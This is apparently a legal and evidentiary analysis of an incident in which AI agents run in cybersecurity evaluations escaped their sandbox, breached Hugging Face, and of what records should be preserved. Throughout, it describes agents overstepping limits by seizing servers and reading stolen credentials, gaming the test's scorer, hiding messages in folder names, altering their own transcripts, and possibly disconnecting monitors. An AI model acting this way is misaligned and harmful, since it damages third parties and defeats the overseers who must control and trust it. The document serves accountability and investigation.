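Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its control of app sales on Android phones. Google's internal chat tool deleted many messages after 24 hours unless employees turned history on. Google left that choice to employees even when they had been told to preserve evidence. According to Legal Dive, Epic argued that any administrator could have turned history on for everyone concerned, but that Google "chose not to change the setting".

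Google's defence followed the wording of Rule 37(e) closely. In court papers collected in Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, the company said it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule "does not call for perfection". It also denied any prejudice to the plaintiffs, arguing that they already had a huge quantity of emails, contracts and presentations and could not explain what unique evidence the chats would have added.

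Judge James Donato heard witnesses and rejected this defence in March 2023. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue, but wanted to see the evidence at the end of fact discovery, the stage when the two sides exchange evidence, before deciding on any non-monetary sanction. That December, he told jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have been unfavourable to Google, according to The Blaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*. The jury found for Epic, but Epic had plenty of other evidence, so it is impossible to know how much the instruction contributed.

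In a post-trial order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated that Google had "willfully failed to preserve" substantive business messages. It also described testimony that employees widely understood they should discuss sensitive topics in ways that left nothing to preserve. Google had told its staff to preserve evidence, but it still lost the argument because it let its software keep deleting messages. The case is relevant to any company whose engineers handle security incidents in chat channels.

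### Why keeping records is different from handing them over

Judges try to match the burden of preserving evidence to the stakes of the case and the likely value of the material, a principle lawyers call proportionality. It usually limits what a company must hand over more than what it must keep, because searching records, reading them and removing whatever is private or legally privileged costs much more than storing them. A company can also delete surplus records later, but may be unable to recover any it deletes wrongly.

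In the copyright case, OpenAI relied on the difference between preserving evidence and producing it. In a letter to the court in November 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued that the earlier disputes had mainly concerned preservation and that none of Wang's rulings had settled which conversations it must produce. The publishers had asked for 120 million of them and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI produced those in December with more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result "unusable". In March 2026 the judge ordered the company to hand over another 88 million logs but put off an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Saving the logs had not committed OpenAI to producing them, and it could contest every step. The fifteen states would likewise need a subpoena or a lawsuit to obtain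 anything OpenAI kept for them.

One of OpenAI's main objections to keeping the ChatGPT logs was that they hold strangers' private conversations. That objection would carry little weight here, because an ExploitGym transcript records software working on a test. But some transcripts contain other people's secrets, because the agents copied credentials and private data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face might reasonably want OpenAI to destroy its copies. A sensible compromise would be to keep one copy that only lawyers and investigators can open, and delete the others once Hugging Face and the officials have agreed.

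OpenAI could also ask the states to accept only some of the records from the ExploitGym runs. For example, it might offer all the transcripts from runs in which any agent misused the package server, plus a random sample of the rest. It would be safest to propose this in writing and keep all the records until the states answer.

### The steps of a legal hold

US lawyers often trace the legal hold, which suspends deletion, to *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision that the News Plaintiffs cite against OpenAI. The steps of a hold normally go in this order, though in an emergency the first four may all happen on one day.

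1. A company lawyer decides that litigation is reasonably foreseeable, and records the date and the reasons.
2. The lawyer sets the scope by listing the events, the period and the kinds of record. OpenAI could start with the letter's eleven categories, extend the period back to April, and add what it told customers about safety.
3. The legal team identifies the people and systems that hold the records. The people include on-call responders and the executives they reported to, as well as outside firms such as CrowdStrike whose files OpenAI may have a right to obtain. For the systems, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, recommend an inventory of prompts, outputs and telemetry that also shows how long each system keeps its data.
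4. Engineers switch off automatic deletion in those systems and check that it has stopped. If security staff need to wipe a compromised machine, someone copies it first.
5. Administrators change the settings of chat tools centrally, so that nothing depends on each employee's choice. The company also tells staff not to discuss the matter in apps with disappearing messages.
6. Everyone on the list gets a written notice and confirms having read it. The lawyer keeps a log of what the company saved, who saved it and what had already gone, which can later serve as evidence of reasonable steps.
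7. The lawyer reviews the hold regularly, to catch new systems and the laptops of people who are leaving. Only a recorded decision should narrow or end the hold, ideally with the other side's agreement, as in October 2025.

Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises companies, warn that traditional legal holds miss short-lived and machine-generated data. For example, telling employees not to delete their emails doesn't stop a computer from discarding a transcript at the end of a run.

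### When OpenAI's duty began

A judge would ask when a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have expected litigation over the breach. Three dates are plausible candidates.

The earliest date an official could argue for is 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over its package server, with an unauthorized user account and plug-ins that let them run commands. OpenAI took the server offline and saved its storage, and on 6 July it reported the security flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have foreseen a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in on 5 July, because the server was OpenAI's own and the agents didn't enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. An official could respond that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking into computers and already thought the evidence worth saving, but engineers also save storage simply to find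 out what went wrong. The date might still matter for a few records that were relevant to older disputes. For instance, Florida had sued on 1 June over suppressed safety warnings, so OpenAI may already have had to keep some staff complaints about safety.

The case for 20 July is much stronger. By the end of that day OpenAI had matched the stolen credentials, concluded that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already called the FBI, according to one of Reuters' sources. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not formally begun, so OpenAI had reason to keep its records apart from any lawsuit. OpenAI could answer that its evidence was still preliminary and that Hugging Face was cooperating, not threatening to sue. That would be fair, but Hugging Face was not the only possible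 plaintiff. Its customers might sue, and so might the owners of the other accounts the agents had used. Regulators were also unlikely to ignore the breach once OpenAI announced it the next day.

OpenAI's use of outside lawyers and experts also suggests that it expected litigation in July. In its technical report, the company lists outside lawyers, and experts "retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike, among those who worked on the response. Companies often hire experts through lawyers so that they can later withhold the experts' work as material prepared in anticipation of litigation. If OpenAI claimed that protection for a CrowdStrike memo from late July, it could not easily deny that it had expected litigation at the time. OpenAI doesn't say when it hired CrowdStrike, but it publicly named the firm on 29 July, five days before the attorneys general wrote.

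OpenAI would presumably prefer a start date of 3 August. It could argue that it learned of the states' interest only from the letter, and that it had no reason to expect Iowa or Utah to bring a consumer-protection case over an internal test that, by its account, had not affected its customers' data. This might persuade a judge about a few records that matter only to such a case, such as old marketing claims. The argument is weak for records of the breach itself, which Hugging Face or anyone else suing over the intrusion would also have needed. The best-supported date for those records is 20 July, or 21 July if a judge allows OpenAI a day to react.

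Whether the duty to preserve evidence began on 20 July or 3 August could make a large difference to what OpenAI had to keep. In the copyright case, OpenAI said it kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days after marking them for deletion. If it deleted staff chat messages on the same schedule, a hold on 20 July would have saved messages back to 20 June, including those about the 27 June alert, while a hold on 3 August would have saved them back only to 4 July. A duty that began on 20 July would also have covered the clean-up, when OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and started rebuilding the compromised systems. OpenAI would then have needed to copy the evidence on those systems before wiping them.

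## Finding and saving the records of AI agents

Software wrote most of the evidence about the breach. This evidence is stored on servers, in model files and with other companies, often in forms that a lawyer would not recognise as a document. Different kinds of records prove different things, so having many records of one kind may not make up for losing another.

### What each kind of record can prove

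The agents' first message board consisted of ordinary text files they left on the package server. When they set up a new board in July, they wrote their messages in folder names instead, so a backup that kept the contents of files but not the folder names would have lost the whole July conversation. Notes like these can prove what one agent told the others and when, but not that a particular agent read a note or acted on it.

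To learn why an agent acted as it did, an investigator needs the transcripts. They show what the agent read and what it did next. They also contain the agent's written reasoning, which is the closest thing to a statement of motive, though it may omit things that influenced the agent.

Server and network logs show when an agent acted more reliably than why. OpenAI dates the first write to the July message board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July and describes it as agents setting up a way to communicate. The outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research also had transcripts. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the agent that started the main board posted a request for help at around 23:00, about seven hours after it made its first test folders. The 16:01 write was therefore probably a test by an agent that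 had not yet thought of talking to anyone, which nobody could have told from the log.

The package server's logs also make it hard to tell who did what. Before OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, many agents shared one password, and afterwards they could post without logging in. To attribute a message to a particular agent, the reviewers had to find the matching command in a transcript.

With a model's weights, an investigator can run the model many times and measure how often it behaves in a certain way, but can't establish what happened on 11 July. The measurement matters if OpenAI argues that the breach was a freak event, but it depends heavily on the instructions and software used with the model. In tests after the breach, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that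 ChatGPT uses.

The evaluation settings are therefore important evidence. They include the instructions each agent received, its tools, how much reasoning it could do, the network rules and the program that scored its answers. Of all the machine-made records, they best show OpenAI's own choices. The published version of ExploitGym cannot replace them because OpenAI used a different scoring program. OpenAI also tightened the package server's rules on 5 and 6 July and cut network access much further on 20 July, so a copy of the settings made in August would describe a different system from the one the agents escaped.

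Other companies hold the rest of the records. Hugging Face has its own logs of the intrusion. From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored files in a customer's account at a company OpenAI calls Organization 1, and they ran commands on a test system that another customer had rented from Modal, a cloud provider. JFrog has OpenAI's reports of the flaws in the package server's software. The code-paste sites and screenshot services that OpenAI mentioned may not keep the agents' material for long. The attorneys general wrote only to OpenAI, so they had to ask these companies separately if they wanted them to save anything.

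### What OpenAI saved, and when

The table combines OpenAI's technical report with what it told the reviewers.

| Date in July | Saved or secured | Shut down, wiped or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Storage of the compromised package server | The server itself, along with the first message board |
| 19–20 | Files from the Organization 1 account; a copy of the July message board | ExploitGym runs; compromised machines; a research cluster, a database and storage systems, which OpenAI began to rebuild |
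| By 23 | Weights of the research model and its close relatives | All work that used those models |
| 25 | | Training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 | | One more version of the model, which was still running |

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a new package server running by 01:16 the next morning. In its August post, the company described the loss of the first message board as a "side effect" of this rebuild. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarised an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference and wrote more bluntly that the company "deletes the messages". OpenAI also told the reviewers that the switch to a new server had erased every message on the old board.

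All of these accounts describe the live server. If the 5 July copy of its storage was complete, the messages survived there. In August OpenAI quoted the first post, from 12 May, and dated it to the minute. This is some evidence that the messages survived, but OpenAI might have taken the quotation from the agent's transcript. The reviewers can't settle this, since they saw no message-board activity dated between 26 June and 6 July and only one transcript from before the rebuild. An official who wants the early messages should ask specifically for the 5 July copy.

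There may also have been a second server to copy. In its timeline entry for 17 June, OpenAI describes agents exchanging messages on "the second Artifactory instance" (Artifactory is the package server's software). OpenAI doesn't explain what happened to that instance or whether the 5 July copy included it.

Agents may have been able to change the message board for a week before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. They had forged administrator credentials for the package server on 13 July and took over the cluster it ran on on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent successfully deleting a message and thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way. But they had no transcripts from 19 July, when deletion would have been easiest, and did not check that day. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI also disabled 311 sections of the server that agents had used for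 messages. It hasn't said whether it made the copy before or after that.

OpenAI secured the weights more thoroughly than anything else it has described. It encrypted the research model, moved the model's saved versions (checkpoints) into restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using, and began changing the encryption keys. These were sensible security measures, and they should leave the evidence intact as long as nobody loses a key and OpenAI can show that the stored files match the ones it removed. The extra checkpoint of 29 July suggests that OpenAI's first inventory was incomplete.

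According to OpenAI, the agents that regained administrator access to the package server on 19 July ran on a different internal model, from the same family as its later model Astra. OpenAI doesn't mention locking down that model's weights, which a record of the 19 July episode would also need.

### Wiping machines that hold evidence

After an intruder has controlled a machine, security staff want to reimage it, which means replacing everything on its disk with a clean installation, because the intruder may have hidden a way back in. But lawyers want the disk kept exactly as the intruder left it.

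OpenAI had good reasons to hurry. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the company's cloud systems and took control of one of the machines the package server ran on. They could also issue themselves new administrator credentials whenever they needed to, so removing an account would not have kept them out for long. Leaving those machines running for a week so that experts could study them would have been irresponsible.

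OpenAI may have been able to save the records and still wipe the machines. A cloud customer can usually copy a machine's disk, disconnect the machine and then wipe it, with a delay of minutes or hours. Working memory is harder to save because its contents vanish when the machine shuts down, and it may hold programs and keys that were never written to the disk.

OpenAI states in its technical report that it used "a controlled process to preserve and remove" the files in the Organization 1 account. It clearly saved those files before removing them, since its staff found the Hugging Face credentials among the preserved copies. OpenAI also describes wiping and rebuilding the reimaged machines, the cluster, the database and the storage systems, but it doesn't say whether it copied their contents first. A firm like CrowdStrike would normally ask for such copies, but anyone judging OpenAI's compliance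 should treat their existence as unproven until the company produces a list of them.

A missing copy would matter more for some machines than for others. If a worker machine sent its logs to a central system before OpenAI wiped the machine, the central logs may replace most of what was lost. The database is more of a concern. OpenAI doesn't identify it, but if it belonged to the package server, it may have held the dates of entries and the accounts that made them. A copy of the folders alone might lack those details. The storage systems could have held almost anything, though the transcripts from 7 to 13 July evidently survived, because OpenAI gave them to the reviewers in August.

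Some evidence may have disappeared before the responders acted. According to OpenAI's timeline, workloads and storage volumes that agents had created were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the runs. The timeline doesn't identify who deleted them. If agents did, OpenAI would have had little chance to copy them first, but if staff did, there should be a record of the decision.

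The secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, the programs that report activity on each machine. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them to interfere with the tool's logs, and they may not have had time. But much of the company's account of 19 July depends on that tool, so it would help to know whether anyone checked for interference.

### What METR and Redwood had to work with

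One of the reviewers' two main sources was the copy of the July message board, which came from one section of the package server and contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents had begun their messages with "zz", which put them at the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. About 1.2 million entries started that way.

Nearly nine in ten of the 1.2 million entries were pieces of files that agents sent each other through the board. Because a folder name can hold only a little text, the agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The pieces belonged to about 6,000 files, of which the reviewers could fully reassemble 4,489. Another 63,000 or so entries were individual messages. Including a few thousand more that the reviewers could not classify with confidence, the total is over 70,000 messages and files.

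The other 18.8 million entries are worth saving because they are traces of what agents tried to reach, including agents that may never have posted a message. Wijk and colleagues examined them with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that the entries weren't deliberate communication. Judging from a sample, however, they believed that more than 90% had to do with agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that less than 5% looked like normal use of the server.

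The transcripts came in two batches. OpenAI chose the first, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of particular software flaws. To test this method, the reviewers took 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face and looked for the agents that had written them. They found three, and OpenAI later found six. OpenAI then ran a larger check and estimated the batch's coverage at roughly 30%. A company whose legal hold kept only the transcripts matching those search terms would have lost the records of most of the relevant activity.

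For the second batch, OpenAI searched ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the name of the message board. The search found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Allowing for overlap, the batches totalled about 1,300 transcripts.

The reviewers tested the combined set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and asking an AI agent to search every transcript for the author. The agent found the exact command behind 93 messages and only the likely author of six more. It could not identify an author for the remaining message. From this, Wijk and colleagues estimated that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but contained only a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Because the sample was small, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

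The missing part has two main causes. One is that an agent's container, the isolated workspace in which it ran commands, occasionally reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. One agent puzzled in its reasoning over messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. Using a separate method, the reviewers estimated that resets had removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

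Other transcripts stop too soon. In three of the 100 test cases, the message appeared on the board after its author's transcript had ended, by 30 minutes in one case and about three and a half hours in another. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The reviewers suspected that an outside process had killed them but couldn't identify it. OpenAI's logs of when it started and stopped each run might reveal the cause, and would also show whether a person intervened a day before Hugging Face cut the agents off.

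The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates fell within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, and the test overrepresented stretches of transcript with many known times. The estimates are good enough to show how an attack developed over several days, but they are weak evidence of whether an agent used a password before or after OpenAI received a particular alert.

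OpenAI told the reviewers that it couldn't reconstruct the exact times with the time and computing power available. But when the reviewers asked for the true times of 20 actions as a check, OpenAI retrieved all of them. So the information existed in August, at least for some transcripts, and the legal hold should cover whatever system stores it.

The reviewers' figures may also contain errors made by AI agents. The reviewers had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while drawing an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught these errors but expected that there were others, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. To use the figures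 in court, a state would need the original transcripts and probably also the analysing agents' instructions and outputs.

### Why 1,300 transcripts are too few for the letter

Wijk and colleagues wanted to know how the agents behaved and worked together. Nearly complete records of the agents on the main board were enough for this, and a missing tenth would be unlikely to change the conclusions. The preservation request from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the fourteen other officials covers much more than the main board.

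OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July ExploitGym runs. Even if that means only 20,000, the reviewers saw fewer than 7% of the transcripts. The selection rule also excluded whole groups of records that the officials had listed:

| Category in the letter | What the selection leaves out |
|---|---|
| 3: the research model | Its training runs, and evaluations in which it never used the main board |
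| 5: exposed credentials on other services | The few accounts that agents entered during other evaluations |
| 6: attack tests | Most of the July agents, and nearly all ExploitGym runs from before 7 July |
| 7: earlier intrusions | Nearly everything from May and June, and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July |
| 8: notes left by agents | The first message board, and notes in other places |

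The last row includes communications outside the main board. Some agents were already exchanging messages through a different part of the package server about five hours before the main board began. Others shared files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized messages that passed through the package server in that period, but the estimate excludes anything the agents sent by other routes.

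The transcripts of agents that never found the board are also worth keeping, because nobody can check some of OpenAI's published findings without them. For example, OpenAI reported that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could reason about their task. To verify that, an expert would need to know how many agents ran at each level of effort, including those that never joined.

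Limited storage space is a weak reason for not keeping the transcripts. Many of them ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If 50,000 agents had each produced ten million tokens, at roughly four characters per token, the text would be about two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Full copies of the wiped machines would take far more space.

OpenAI also probably kept more records than it showed the reviewers. In its technical report, the company describes reviewing the reasoning, actions and outputs from "millions of model rollouts" (a rollout is one run of a model on a task), so it must have had a large archive of past training and evaluation runs in July and August. Only OpenAI can say whether that archive includes every ExploitGym run and whether the company has stopped deleting from it.

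### Proving that the records are genuine

Before a court relies on a record, someone has to authenticate it by giving good grounds to believe that it is what they claim it is. This is usually routine for a company's server logs. It could be harder here because some agents altered parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, so the transcripts remain useful. But the reviewers knew that their search had missed at least one case, and more skilful alterations would have been harder to find.

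OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". It's unclear how this fits with the reviewers' finding, which was based on transcripts from OpenAI. OpenAI may have been describing different runs, or its monitors may have read a separate log that the agents couldn't alter. If such a log exists, it is better evidence than the transcripts, and OpenAI should save both so that an expert can compare them.

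A checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, is the standard tool for showing that the file hasn't changed. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the code. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14), a qualified person can certify a copy in writing, usually by comparing checksums, so a party often doesn't have to call a witness. OpenAI should have calculated checksums for the storage copy of 5 July, the board copy of 20 July and each checkpoint before it moved the weights.

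A checksum can only reveal changes made to a record after it is calculated. One from 20 July would show that nobody at OpenAI had edited the message board since then, which a suspicious attorney general would want to know first. But it couldn't show whether an agent had edited the board on 19 July. To check that, OpenAI would need an earlier copy or a record that the agents could not access.

Hugging Face's logs are the best candidate for the second, because a company other than OpenAI created them and had analysed and disclosed the intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was involved. The two companies' records have already matched in one such test, which would not have happened if one company's records had been forged. On 20 July, Hugging Face told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

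The logs could also help resolve smaller discrepancies. OpenAI's technical report puts the first command that an agent ran on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI illustrates this step with a line of reasoning in which an agent celebrates running a command "at 17:24:54". The second agent may have repeated what the first did, or its clock may have been wrong. Hugging Face's log for that server should show which commands arrived and when, and an investigator could match each command to a transcript.

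Even these logs may not be fully reliable, because the agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems too. Records from a third company, such as the cloud providers that Hugging Face rents its servers from, would help where the first two companies' records disagree. An agent could conceivably have changed a log at one company, but agents are much less likely to have made matching changes at all three.

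### A checklist for judging whether the records were kept

OpenAI should be able to answer these questions with documents from the time, not from memory.

- Is there a list of every ExploitGym run, with the model, the settings, the start and end times and the location of each transcript?
- Can someone still open the storage copy of 5 July, and does it include the first message board and the second package server?
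- Does the copy of 20 July contain all 20 million entries, with their folder names and dates?
- For each machine that OpenAI wiped, does a log show who copied it and when, or why nobody did?
- Has OpenAI kept the exact times of agents' actions, and any separate logs that its monitors use?
- Do the checksums of the stored weights match those of the originals, and does OpenAI still have the keys?
- Has OpenAI asked the outside companies to keep their records, and has anyone compared a sample with its own?

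## Checking the letter's allegations and OpenAI's public account

The fifteen attorneys general wrote their letter before OpenAI had explained much. They took their facts from Reuters, the BBC, the technology site Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's interim timeline and OpenAI's first post. Most of their allegations have held up. They were probably wrong about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, though OpenAI had publicly given much the same explanation. Their strangest allegation, about notes an agent left for its successors, is still unproven.

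### Whether OpenAI had checked the sandbox

The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its testing environment was isolated. They seem to have inferred this from the escape. OpenAI wrote in its August post that it "had tested and validated this sandbox", and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. The company doesn't describe or date the tests. No outsider has checked them, because METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of their review.

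The timing makes OpenAI's claim less reassuring. The company brought a rebuilt package server online early on 6 July. Its timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside websites through the new server that day, without identifying who made them. If staff made them, they were a test of sorts, and the server passed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. An agent reached a public bug-tracking site at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that the outside reviewers studied.

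A single test log could disprove an official's allegation that OpenAI never tested the sandbox. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI restarted the evaluations after some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

### What OpenAI knew during the attack

The officials alleged that OpenAI was unaware of the escape during the hacking, and that it identified its agents only after Hugging Face detected the intrusion and called the FBI. OpenAI's technical report supports nearly all of this. The alert that led the company to its agents came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face cut them off, and OpenAI wrote that nothing pointed to Hugging Face until the next day. The claim about the FBI depends on one of Reuters' unnamed sources, but according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that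 it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

In its first post, right after describing how a model had found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That sentence is hard to defend because the team had discovered a later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The officials also wrote that the model ran "without reasonable controls or oversight". OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company says the version it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. The admission is still damaging, because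 OpenAI had the right kind of tool and didn't use it on tests from which it had deliberately removed other safeguards.

### Warnings from May to July

To show that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks", the officials cited three details reported by Reuters: the notes, monitoring systems that had been disconnected in earlier tests, and staff who struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI has since disclosed stronger evidence of this than any of those details.

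| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | The port sweep and, behind it, agents using the message board | The run continued |
| 5 July | An administrator-level takeover of the package server | Staff rebuilt the server; some evaluations paused, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

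OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. But the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier, and another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI doesn't explain why neither group's knowledge reached those leaders. The reason would help show whether the company was careless or unlucky.

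In OpenAI's defence, its staff fixed and reported the flaw they had found, and they had no precedent for agents attacking an outside company for days. But on 26 May, agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials to create a repository there and run a small program that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach. Still, if OpenAI had followed up the forbidden internet access in late May, it might have found agents misusing other people's Hugging Face accounts six weeks before the intrusion.

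OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording comes close to admitting fault, so it would be more useful to a state's lawyers. Axios quoted the first.

The disconnected monitoring is potentially the most serious detail Reuters reported, and it has the least support. It comes from one person, and Reuters didn't report who or what had disconnected the systems. Agents may have done it to avoid being caught, or engineers may have done it for a routine reason. Casar (2026), the congressman who led the August letter from 29 House members, complained in a letter to Altman on 2 September that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the disconnection in any document.

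### The notes "for future versions of itself"

The allegation about the notes comes from a single passage in a Reuters report. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the notes, which contained instructions for escaping, were in part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Reuters could not link the notes to the breach.

The officials quoted the passage without that caveat and presented the notes as a red flag that had put OpenAI on notice. Reuters dated the notes to before the July test but did not report when OpenAI's staff found them. If nobody read them until late July, they could not have warned the company before the test. OpenAI said the story contained inaccuracies but never identified them, so it is impossible to tell whether it disputes the reporting on the notes.

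The message board that OpenAI disclosed in August, which was on its package server, resembles the notes in several ways. The board was in OpenAI's infrastructure and dated from May. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet partly by using information from it, and a month later they were sharing the exact form of the requests that worked. Someone who heard about this second-hand could easily describe it as instructions for escaping. The phrase "future versions of itself" could also come from the agents' habit of leaving notes as memory aids.

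The match isn't perfect, because Reuters described one agent writing for its successors, whereas the board let many agents talk to one another, often at the same time. Accounts of the first note also differ. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, a report on the company's Black Hat talk, states that the model discovered within a day of 7 May that it could write files to the server, then left a note about this for other agents. According to OpenAI's written report, an agent left a file by accident on 8 May, and the first real message, on 12 May, only asked for a missing file. If Axios is right, the first note is quite close to what Reuters' sources described.

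An episode from the breach also resembles the Reuters story. On 9 July the agent that had started the main message board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent decided to hand over its work to the newcomer, which Wijk and colleagues call its designated successor, and posted its notes in encoded pieces. But this happened too late to be an earlier warning, and the notes were mostly about cheating on the test.

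No source confirms whether the notes and the message board are the same thing. Neither OpenAI nor the outside reviewers mention the Reuters passage, and several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models had been improvising message boards of various kinds since at least May. Reuters's sources probably meant the first board or something posted on it. Until OpenAI confirms that, an official should cite the board, which OpenAI has admitted existed, and treat the notes as an unverified report.

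### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attorneys general said the agent broke into Hugging Face "to steal an answer key". This fairly paraphrased OpenAI's first post, which said the models had gone there to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and reasoning.

The agents could produce the answers by the time of the attack. Each answer in ExploitGym is a flag, a code computed from details of the task and a secret value called a seed. Within an hour of the main board's first message, one agent suggested that the test used the default seed, which would let any agent calculate its own flag. Another agent later extracted a real flag from its target program and found that it matched the one calculated with the default seed.

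The agents didn't think this would be enough. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. In many tasks, that weakness could not be exploited. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, including swapping the target program for an easier one and faking the record of their commands. They hoped that other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

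OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. OpenAI concedes in its blog post that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

The reviewers' conclusion is well supported but not certain. They wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the scorer, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Some of the attackers had other goals. One leading coordinator thought Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs, which the attackers could then replace. Agents also took a 731-megabyte private file belonging to CyberGym, a similar test that shares many of ExploitGym's tasks, so the idea that they were after test material has some basis.

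OpenAI never fully corrected its account. Its technical report still said that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Its blog post of the same day also gave that as a primary driver, but then explained the agents' worry about the scorer. A state drafting a complaint could safely allege that the agents acted "to cheat on a test", but OpenAI could dispute "to steal an answer key". Correcting the motive doesn't help OpenAI much, because models that already had the answers and broke into another company to make their cheating look legitimate are, if anything, more worrying.

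### The 17,000 actions and the four other services

The figure of more than 17,000 "attacker actions" is accurate as a minimum. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attackers carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, of which Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) puts the number recovered at about 17,600. The figure therefore counts the actions Hugging Face could recover from its records. It would be a poor basis for counting legal violations, since one break-in can produce thousands of recorded events.

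The officials attributed all of this to one agent, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents joined the attack, out of roughly 1,200 that used the main message board. About 95% of those involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim about four other services came from the BBC, which reported that the agent had found four logins online. OpenAI had disclosed the same number on 28 July. It said agents used one account to relay traffic and stage attacks, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which OpenAI said played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

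In its August report, OpenAI described two of the outside targets in detail. The storage account was at Organization 1, and the relay was apparently the CyberGym application on Modal. "Login" is a poor description of the relay access, because the application's public address required no authentication and the agents exploited the application to take control. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. OpenAI still hasn't named the services behind the two read-only accounts. It has also admitted that agents entered "a few" more accounts during other evaluations, but hasn't said how many.

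The letter's number is right, but its opening claim that the model broke into "several computer networks" needs qualification. OpenAI reports that, apart from Hugging Face, the agents got into individual customers' accounts and one customer's application, not the providers' own networks. The agents did take over part of OpenAI's network, though the officials could hardly have known that on 3 August.

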